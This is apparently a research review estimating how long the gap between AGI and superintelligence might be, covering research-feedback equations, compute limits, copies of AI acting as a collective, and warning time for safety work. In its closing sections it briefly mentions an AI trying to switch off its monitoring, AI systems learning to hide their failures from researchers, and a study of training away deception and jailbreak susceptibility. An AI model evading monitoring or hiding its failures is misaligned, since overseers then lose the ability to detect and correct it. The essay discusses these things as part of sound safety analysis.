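- **A** is the level of the technology, which here means how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they help less, because they duplicate one another's work and are harder to coordinate.
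- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Let C be the computing power devoted to research. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

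dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ is greater than β, and more time if β is greater. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

### What a slowdown does to the feedback

In this equation, a human-level slowdown could either lower δ, which would cause a one-time, lasting drop in the pace, or raise β, which would make ideas get harder to find at a faster rate from then on. The hypothetical cases below all assume λ = 0.6 and a fully automated workforce.

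| Case | Exponent of A | First doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown (β = 0.4) | 1.2 | 3 months | 26 days | 17 months | 4 months |
| δ falls to a quarter (β = 0.4) | 1.2 | 12 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 17 months |
| β rises to 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 months | 19 months | 7.6 years | 61 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The two kinds of slowdown delay this gain by similar amounts. If only δ falls, progress is still accelerating afterwards, and the next thousandfold gain takes less than a year and a half. It takes a human lifetime if β rises, because the same automation then no longer produces an explosion.

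Running out of people to copy looks more like a fall in δ. Developers lose an efficient way of learning and have to use less efficient ones, but that loss doesn't make each later step harder than the last. Anyone arguing for the bottom row has to explain why the difficulty of finding ideas would start to rise *faster* at around the human level. One possible reason is that early automated researchers would first use up the ideas that people had published but never tried.

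### Estimates of the feedback

Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Forethought uses the same letter for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and Forethought's ratio is 1.5. From here on, *r* means Forethought's ratio.

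Eth and Davidson explain r with an example in which AI systems write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires four papers, it also takes two months, so the pace of progress stays the same. Progress speeds up if the doubling requires fewer papers and slows down if it requires more. For example, three papers would take six weeks, while six would take three months.

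For real values, they turned mostly to analyses by Epoch AI of how research effort and efficiency had grown together.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

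The image-recognition estimate, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjusted for improvements that these studies mostly miss, such as better prompting and new abilities, and their best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. That range includes both explosive growth and growth that slows down.

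Growth can be fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. That could be enough to hide a moderate slowdown during the first year after AGI.

These estimates are seriously limited as evidence about the human-level slowdown because they mostly measure catch-up algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for abilities that AI systems already have. If the slowdown argument is right, progress should slow on abilities that no earlier system had. The estimates account for those mainly through the upward adjustment, which Eth and Davidson made by judgement.

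### Why cheaper AI may not be smarter

The A in this equation measures efficiency, not intelligence, so each AI researcher stays at the human level but becomes cheaper to run. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

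It's a lower bound on research labour, though, and abilities outside research might not keep up. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not let current systems excel in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the output. He also warns that a measure can go to infinity without much changing. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on that kind of task.

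Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this distinction by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback depends only on narrow capabilities. Each successive improvement in efficiency may raise broad capabilities by less, for instance if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms but lacks the data to surpass them at other practical work. This would closely resemble the human-level slowdown, but it wouldn't appear in β.

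Suppose that before AGI, efficiency grows tenfold a year, and each tenfold gain adds ten points to both narrow and broad capabilities. After AGI, automated research produces three tenfold gains a year, each of which still adds ten points to narrow capabilities but only two to broad ones. AI then gains 30 points a year in narrow capabilities such as AI research, and six in broad ones. Broad progress is slower than the ten points a year before AGI, even though research is three times as fast.

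Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress in narrow tasks could eventually lead to progress on work that is harder to check. The most plausible route is a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, but nobody has shown that narrow research ability would be enough to invent one.

### Generation time

The feedback equation treats improvement as smooth, but an improved AI can't help with research until someone has built it. The time this takes, called the generation time, depends on the type of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, through months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The quickest types of improvement also run out sooner. An AI can redesign its surrounding software many times in an afternoon, but the gains will probably stop if the model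 itself stays the same.

Ord retells a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI systems work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. In the model, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if every doubling takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into those four years, so the speed stays finite.

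Ord therefore concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. He finds it more plausible that AI progress would speed up until generations can't get any shorter, then continue at a fast exponential rate and eventually level off.

A minimum generation time would lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence, but the interval could still be short because reaching superintelligence takes a finite number of generations. If it takes six generations of six months each, the interval is three years. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the interval falls to 22 months. With the same 20% reductions but a minimum of four months per generation, it is about 27 months.

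Training a frontier model is one source of delay, but Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model bigger. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

The same approach doesn't work if an AI has to learn from events outside the data centre, because more efficient software can't shorten a growing season. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of delay separately from "frontier hardness", the fall in research productivity as capability advances. Both could increase around human level, so that improvements become harder to find and developers wait longer to learn whether they worked.

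### Scarce computing power for experiments

A fully automated laboratory could have millions of AI researchers competing for the same chips. AI research uses a lot of computing power, mostly for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

Suppose experiments that can't be sped up take a quarter of the time in each research project. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project goes only about three times as fast. If AI does everything else instantly, the project goes four times as fast, which is just enough to offset a drop to a quarter of the old pace.

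This objection also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Software improved in the past while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers may really have come from their bigger experiments. Forethought offers several replies:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale.
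- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose better experiments, remove errors beforehand and stop each run as soon as the result was clear.
- Research could move towards methods that need little computing power, such as improving the software around a model.

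These are good reasons to expect a laboratory to get more out of a fixed supply of chips, and the quarter in the example above could shrink considerably. But Forethought also gives a reason to expect smaller gains. Past increases in computing power let researchers try algorithms at scales nobody had worked at before, where easy improvements had not yet been found. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, where the easy improvements run out.

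Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

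Real companies would also keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for more. This weakens the objection, but companies would still add chips far more slowly than they could add copies of an AI researcher.

### Research judgement

AI progress at choosing good problems and experiments could stall, as it could for any other skill. An AI can learn some of this "research taste" from people's papers and code, but once it matches the best researchers, it has nobody better to copy.

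Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its suggestions with decisions that researchers had already made. Claude's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic only used cases where the human choice had obvious room for improvement, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. The test also covered the choice of a next step, which is easier than deciding which problem to study.

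AI research may be a relatively good field for learning judgement by trial and error, because a small experiment can return a score within hours and a company could run thousands of them. Feedback on the biggest decisions is much slower, since a developer may make only a few full-scale training runs in a year. An AI could therefore become very good at choosing small experiments and still be no better than people at deciding what to build next.

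Poor judgement wouldn't necessarily stop the feedback, because the equation already assumes that AI researchers get cheaper without getting smarter. But if thousands of copies share the same judgement, they may choose the same experiments, which would lower λ. In the invented example, reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.3 with β at 0.4 lowers the exponent to 0.9, and the growth rate then falls over time.

### The lack of tests above the human level

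Automated researchers have to know whether a change has made the next AI better. They can easily check for efficiency gains at any level of ability by training the old and new versions to the same score and comparing how much computing power each used. For abilities such as strategic advice, they face the same evaluation problem as people do.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to verify, such as running models more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take far more. The result could be a "growth spurt" that ends once the easy improvements have been made. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI nearly eliminates the cost of one, the total cost falls only by about half, however quickly that step was improving.

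Proof checking, contests between models and scored forecasts can still test AI that is better than human experts. An automated laboratory could build many more such tests than people have. But it can take years to find out whether a forecast was right, and a model trained to win competitions or write proofs may not become better at running a hospital. Without better tests, automated research could make AI vastly cheaper and much better at mathematics while barely improving it at other tasks.

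### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

| Level of automation | What the AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 ("collaborates") or higher | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction, or more | Over 90% |
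| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a general instruction, with a human supervising | 26% |
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

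The rise in the share of work from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that automation is spreading quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces.

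Human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Automated review could remove this bottleneck, but only if people trusted it.

Estimates of the effect on productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

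- Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

The first two figures are people's own impressions, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. In tests of AI research skills, models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had between eight and 40 hours, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

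METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey was little help in judging the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before it is fully automated. If it does, some of the speed-up that people expect from AGI will already have happened by the time AGI arrives, leaving less to offset a slowdown.

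Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. In one of its scenarios, the current trend stalls. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. However, the slowdown argument doesn't predict any flattening yet.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

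Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability

Progress is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1. The return to research is the same ratio as Forethought's r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. With these values, the product is greater than 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

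Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate is about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. On these numbers, doubling algorithmic efficiency would make research about 50% more productive, but the next doubling would take twice the effort. Without more people or chips, each doubling would therefore take about a third longer than the last. They conclude that progress isn't self-sustaining at present, although the 9% figure has been rising and could soon pass the threshold.

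That conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which includes every stage of development. If the other numbers stay the same, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is already below the estimated 9%. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year raises the threshold to about 18%. Ord argues more generally that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy.

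All these numbers also come from a period when AI was still catching up with experts in most fields. If each point on the index becomes harder to gain once AI has caught up, the 6.5 will fall and the threshold will rise.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no figures for what companies spend on running AI models for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share, so the current share can't be calculated.

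## Whether many copies of human-level AI amount to superintelligence

A second reply to the slowdown argument is that many copies of a human-level AI would together already be superintelligent. Even if automated research falls short and no single system gets far past the best human experts, developers could still run millions of copies of a system that matches those experts, each thinking much faster than a person. If such a workforce counts as superintelligent, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would last only until developers had enough chips to run it.

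### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

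The collective form is a departure from Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required a single intellect.

Faster chips would speed up a human-level AI, and more copies would make it a collective, but the two aren't interchangeable. Suppose a proof would take one mathematician 30 years, and each step depends on the one before. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast would finish in 11 days. A thousand copies at normal speed may still need most of the 30 years, because nearly all of them would be waiting for the current step to be finished. The copies would do as well as the fast mind at checking 1,000 unrelated proofs.

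Running an AI faster or making more copies of it doesn't make any single system smarter. Someone could therefore expect speed and collective superintelligence soon after AGI, but quality superintelligence only many years later.

### Why a group might pass the human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI could pass the human level through collective work, much as a company can design and build a modern airliner that no individual could. Even if the abstraction barrier held each system at about human level, large groups of systems might keep improving. The researchers imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI.

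AI groups would also have advantages that human organisations lack:

- A law firm that wants a second tax expert has to hire or train one. An AI developer can copy the first, including everything it has learned on the job.
- Identical systems can pool what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience would make to its internal numbers.
- An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

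According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members can divide up work and specialise. Copies of an AI can also divide up work, but it is an open question whether copies of one language model, given different instructions and information, would benefit from specialising. The gains from today's AI groups often come from working in parallel.

### Ten million times the research effort

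In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how large such a workforce could become. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Their two scenarios cover the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort.

| Growth over the decade | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
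| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold (2 times a year) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold (2.5 times a year) | 10-million-fold (5 times a year) |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold (2 times a year) | 10,000-fold (2.5 times a year) |
| AI research effort (the product) | About 10-million-fold (5 times a year) | About 100-trillion-fold (25 times a year) |

The conservative scenario assumes that a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing and that AI research doesn't feed back into faster AI progress. The aggressive scenario assumes such feedback and plenty of room for training runs to keep growing.

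MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline treats all this growth as extra researchers of the same ability. They consider that an underestimate, because developers could choose to run fewer but smarter systems. If AI progress slowed at human level, those smarter systems would be harder to develop, but the baseline wouldn't change much.

To allow for duplicated work, they assume that 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times as fast. They also allow for ideas getting harder to find. On these assumptions, the conservative scenario still produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress, at today's pace, in ten years.

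One objection is that their comparison counts improvements in tools for AI but not for human researchers. In the conservative scenario, they have AI research effort growing by about 400% a year and human research effort by 4%, a ratio of 100. The AI figure includes better chips and software, while the human figure is only a headcount, even though people also get better tools every year. If tools made each person 30% more productive a year (an invented figure), human effort would grow by about 35% a year, and the ratio would fall to about 11.

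The objection is right about the ratio, but it weakens the main argument less, because AI research effort would still grow ten-million-fold. A bigger worry is that the factors in the table depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic case, in which extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for experiments that run in sequence. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort would make progress about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Under their usual assumption about duplicated work, the same increase would make it nearly 180,000 times as fast. How much a huge workforce speeds up research therefore depends mostly on how well the work divides into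 parallel tasks.

### What a million copies add up to

A simple model of group output is

output of N copies = output of one copy × N^λ

where λ plays the same role as it did for research labour. At λ = 0.7, a million copies produce about 16,000 times as much as one, and at λ = 0.4 only about 250 times as much. In that last case, the average copy contributes one four-thousandth of what it could produce alone.

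Amdahl's law sets a separate limit. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting that nobody can shorten, no number of copies and no speed of thought can make the project more than ten times as fast. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives a version of this limit that includes the cost of organising the group:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N × E))

F is the share of the work that agents can divide among themselves, and E is the efficiency that remains after organising them. In the paper's example, agents review code with F and E both at 0.8. Eight agents finish about 3.1 times as fast as one, and 16 agents about 3.8 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed five times, because a fifth of the work can't be divided.

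These two limits allow a rough test of Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI, which is to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in a tenth of the time or less. Suppose there are 20,000 experts, and each AI copy is exactly as good and as fast as one of them. If the same λ applies to people and copies, matching the experts' ten years of work in one year takes about 540,000 copies at λ = 0.7 and 6.3 million at λ = 0.4. Forethought expected developers to be able to run many millions of copies within a few years, which could be enough in either case.

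However, if the experts spent more than one of their ten years waiting for results that nobody could speed up, the AI group would fail the test no matter how many copies it had.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how the output of AI groups grows. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. The copies are identical except for their instructions and what they have seen.

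The number of lines of code an organisation wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. If the 0.31 exponent held up to a million copies, they would together write only about 70 times as much code as one copy.

That extrapolation is unreliable because N never went above eight and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. The exponents may also be too low because N leaves out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues point out that if output were proportional to the size of the whole organisation, their method would give an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1.

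Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. How this share grows in larger groups depends on who talks to whom. Suppose each line of communication takes 2% of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, a group of 51 has no time left for work, but if messages pass up and down a reporting tree, the average agent spends less than 4% of its time on them, however large the group. The trained organisations behaved much more like the tree, which is encouraging for the prospect of running very large groups.

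The organisations also scored higher on some tests. With eight specialists, the model's score on an advanced test of mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39%. But the group also did far more thinking than one agent normally would. Across all the benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the group achieved about four-fifths of the group's gain. Eight agents working separately, with a selector to choose among their answers, scored about as well as the organisation. Teamwork mainly added speed. The researchers estimated that the organisation was about three times as quick as the single agent and nearly twice as quick as the separate agents.

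*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports larger benefits from communication. When agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved 60–94% of the gain from about 100. Agents that worked together in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when they worked in teams and 0.64% when they worked alone. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either one big team or 100 separate agents.

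The same experiments offer some evidence that more copies can make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, teams of ten copies of a small model overtook agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model. The cost comparison probably favours the small model, though, because the researchers priced it by computing time and GPT-5.6 Sol by the amount of text, at rates that presumably include OpenAI's profit.

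A faster mind can do more thinking in the same time, so its advantage depends on whether extra thinking keeps improving its results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested this on four benchmarks by letting agents write between 100,000 and 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). The paper compares their gains with the gain from making more attempts. If one group makes ten attempts, another makes one, and all the attempts are equally good on average, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first group produces the best attempt. That corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts. The agents kept improving throughout, but eventually no faster than they would have by making more attempts.

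An Elo rating depends on how often one side wins, not on the margin. If every attempt at a test scores between 60 and 70, the best of a million attempts can't score more than 70, however high its Elo rating.

Results from larger groups of agents haven't settled whether many copies would amount to superintelligence. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100 agents. Scores kept rising as the teams grew, but each extra agent helped less. They also cite a comparison of 260 set-ups in which teamwork helped less as the individual agent got stronger. If that pattern continues, results from today's weaker models will overstate how much teamwork would add to human-level AI. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the proof doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered.

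The formulas researchers fit to such data can also assume the answer. *AIRA_2* (2026) models how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number and the time they have, using groups of one to eight. Its formula assumes that returns diminish and that unlimited agents would perform perfectly. It may be useful for running eight agents, but it can't show whether a larger group would stop improving before its performance was perfect.

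### Shared blind spots

A million copies of an AI system differ from one another far less than a million people do. If ability follows a normal curve, the best of a million people is nearly five standard deviations above the average, and a group of identical copies has no such outlier. Developers can partly make up for this by copying their best system, which nobody can do with a brilliant person.

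Copying also spreads mistakes. When copies average their estimates of some quantity, the number of independent estimates that their average is worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two copies' errors. If ρ is 0 there is no overlap, and a million copies are worth a million independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth just under ten. Adding another million copies makes almost no difference, whereas adding a few systems with different blind spots could help a lot.

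Human crowds can also lose to one exceptional player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, beat a team called "the world". Four world-class players suggested the team's moves, and tens of thousands of people voted on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that greater ability can be worth a vast number of extra people. One game is weak evidence, and voting is a crude way to organise a team, but the team was more varied than a million copies of one AI would be.

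### Could a crowd have found general relativity?

Discovering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a harder test for a crowd than playing chess because nobody could have listed the possible steps in advance. Suppose a million competent physicists had started working on gravity in 1907, all with unlimited patience but none as gifted as Einstein.

The group would have had most of what it needed to develop general relativity. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The group could have tested a new theory by calculating whether it accounted for the drift, which a competent physicist could do without being able to invent the theory. The mathematician David Hilbert also arrived at essentially the same equations in November 1915, the month Einstein completed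 the theory, although he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer.

Given enough time, a million physicists would probably have discovered general relativity, as long as one of them thought of treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. Suppose each physicist has an independent one-in-a-million chance of proposing this in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. But if their training has convinced all of them that space must be flat, the chance stays close to zero however many there are. Identical copies of an AI would be closer to this second case than a million physicists from different universities would be.

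The crowd would have had a much harder time in 1700. It would have had to invent the geometry first, and nobody had yet measured Mercury's orbit well enough to show the drift. A patient crowd can replace a genius only if it can tell good ideas from bad ones, and without that measurement it could have produced thousands of theories with no way to choose among them.

Developers could make copies less alike by training them on different material or by using several different models. They could also assign some copies to challenge assumptions that the others take for granted. These measures should reduce shared blind spots, but they can't remove those that come from the human writing all the models were trained on.

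### Experience that takes calendar time

Ord points out that copies can't gain experience of events that haven't happened. Running many copies helps greatly when experience consists of many short episodes. Ten thousand copies that each spend a week answering customer complaints collect about 190 years of experience, and the developer can combine what they learned into one system. But at the end of that week, none of them knows whether the customers will come back the following year.

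For some skills, those later consequences matter most. A forester who plants a new mixture of trees learns how well it resists storms when a big storm comes. A million AI foresters could read every record of past storms and plant a million different plots, so they would learn much more from the next storm. But they would still have to wait for it, even if they thought 1,000 times as fast as a person.

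Old records and simulations are least able to replace waiting for real-world results when a situation has no precedent, such as people's response to millions of AI workers.

### Which definitions of superintelligence the copies would meet

| Definition | Would many fast copies of expert-level AI qualify? |
|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Yes, if the chips are fast enough |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Probably, if the copies coordinate well and don't all share the same blind spots |
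| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Probably, on tasks where no more than a tenth of the experts' time is unavoidable waiting |
| A single intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | No, unless tightly linked copies count as one intellect and outdo the best people in quality as well as quantity |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | No |

The ASI entry is the hardest to judge, because Genewein and colleagues require better results on virtually *all* tasks. Forestry and medical trials involve much more unavoidable waiting than mathematics and programming. If enough important tasks involve such waits, a group of copies could far outperform any human organisation in most office work and still not be an ASI.

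The starting point matters too, because their AGI only has to match the median person. A million copies of that AI would include no expert chemists and would probably be worse at chemistry than a good university department, so the copies would first have to catch up with the experts.

After that, the wait would depend mainly on chips and software. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 expert-level copies at first, and the number grows fivefold a year, as AI research effort does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. The developer would have 540,000 copies after about a year and 6.3 million after a little over two and a half years. On tasks that involve little waiting, a group of copies could therefore meet the ASI standard within three years of reaching expert level, even if no copy got smarter.

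## What the interval means for safety planning and warning time

Two forecasts can give the same year for superintelligence but imply different safety work if they give different dates for AGI. Until AGI arrives, people have to prepare for human-level systems without having a real one to study.

For dangers that start beyond the human level, a longer interval should give more *warning time*, the time between clear evidence of a danger and the last point at which acting on it could still help. If AGI itself is dangerous, the deadline for acting is the day it arrives, however long superintelligence takes after that.

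### Two ways to reach superintelligence in ten years

In two hypothetical futures, superintelligence is ten years away. In the first, AGI arrives after two years and superintelligence takes eight more. In the second, AGI takes six years and superintelligence another four. In both, developers release a new generation of AI every six months, clear evidence of a danger from superintelligence appears one year after AGI, and people have to act at least a year before superintelligence arrives.

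| | AGI in 2 years, then 8 more | AGI in 6 years, then 4 more |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare for AGI | 2 years | 6 years |
| Time to study AGI before superintelligence | 8 years | 4 years |
| Generations between the two | 16 | 8 |
| Warning time | 6 years | 2 years |

If countries needed five years to agree on a treaty once they saw the evidence, they would finish a year early in the first future and three years late in the second. But a three-year project to stop human-level AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons would finish a year after AGI in the first future and three years before it in the second.

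Early AGI would be a reason to prioritise safeguards that people can have ready within two years. For example, companies can protect their models from theft, monitor their AI agents and rehearse shutting them down. Many questions about superintelligence could wait until researchers have human-level systems to experiment on.

Late AGI favours slower projects, such as treaties and new approaches to *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Ord said in July 2026 that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because powerful AI could arrive first. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it is still worth five times as much after losing half its value.

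The table assumes that AI improves steadily after AGI. But an eight-year interval could be seven slow years followed by one very fast one, for example if someone invents a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Seven years of studying the old systems might then teach researchers little about the new ones, and they would have less than a year's warning of any new danger.

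### Why extra years could help

One benefit of a long interval is that people would see failures while AI is still weak enough for them to correct. An AI that clumsily tries to switch off its monitoring leaves evidence. Researchers can reproduce the failure, change the training and check whether it recurs. With 16 generations instead of eight, they would get twice as many attempts, and each generation would differ less from the one before. The evidence could still disappear if AI systems learned to hide their failures before researchers had fixed them.

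Institutions would also have more time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem of having too little time by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

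The same arithmetic applies to laws. If a law takes three years to pass, AI makes 30 years' worth of progress in that time if it is improving at ten times its old pace, or nine months' worth if it has slowed to a quarter of its old pace.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Human-level AI could also do much of the safety research itself, and a long interval would give it more time to do so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether current AI can already do some of this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, they set AI agents to work on a small open model:

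1. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research and one another's results.
2. Each agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checks the code. The agents may not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
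5. A separate program scores the result, and the agents start again. They continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

The score on each test is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

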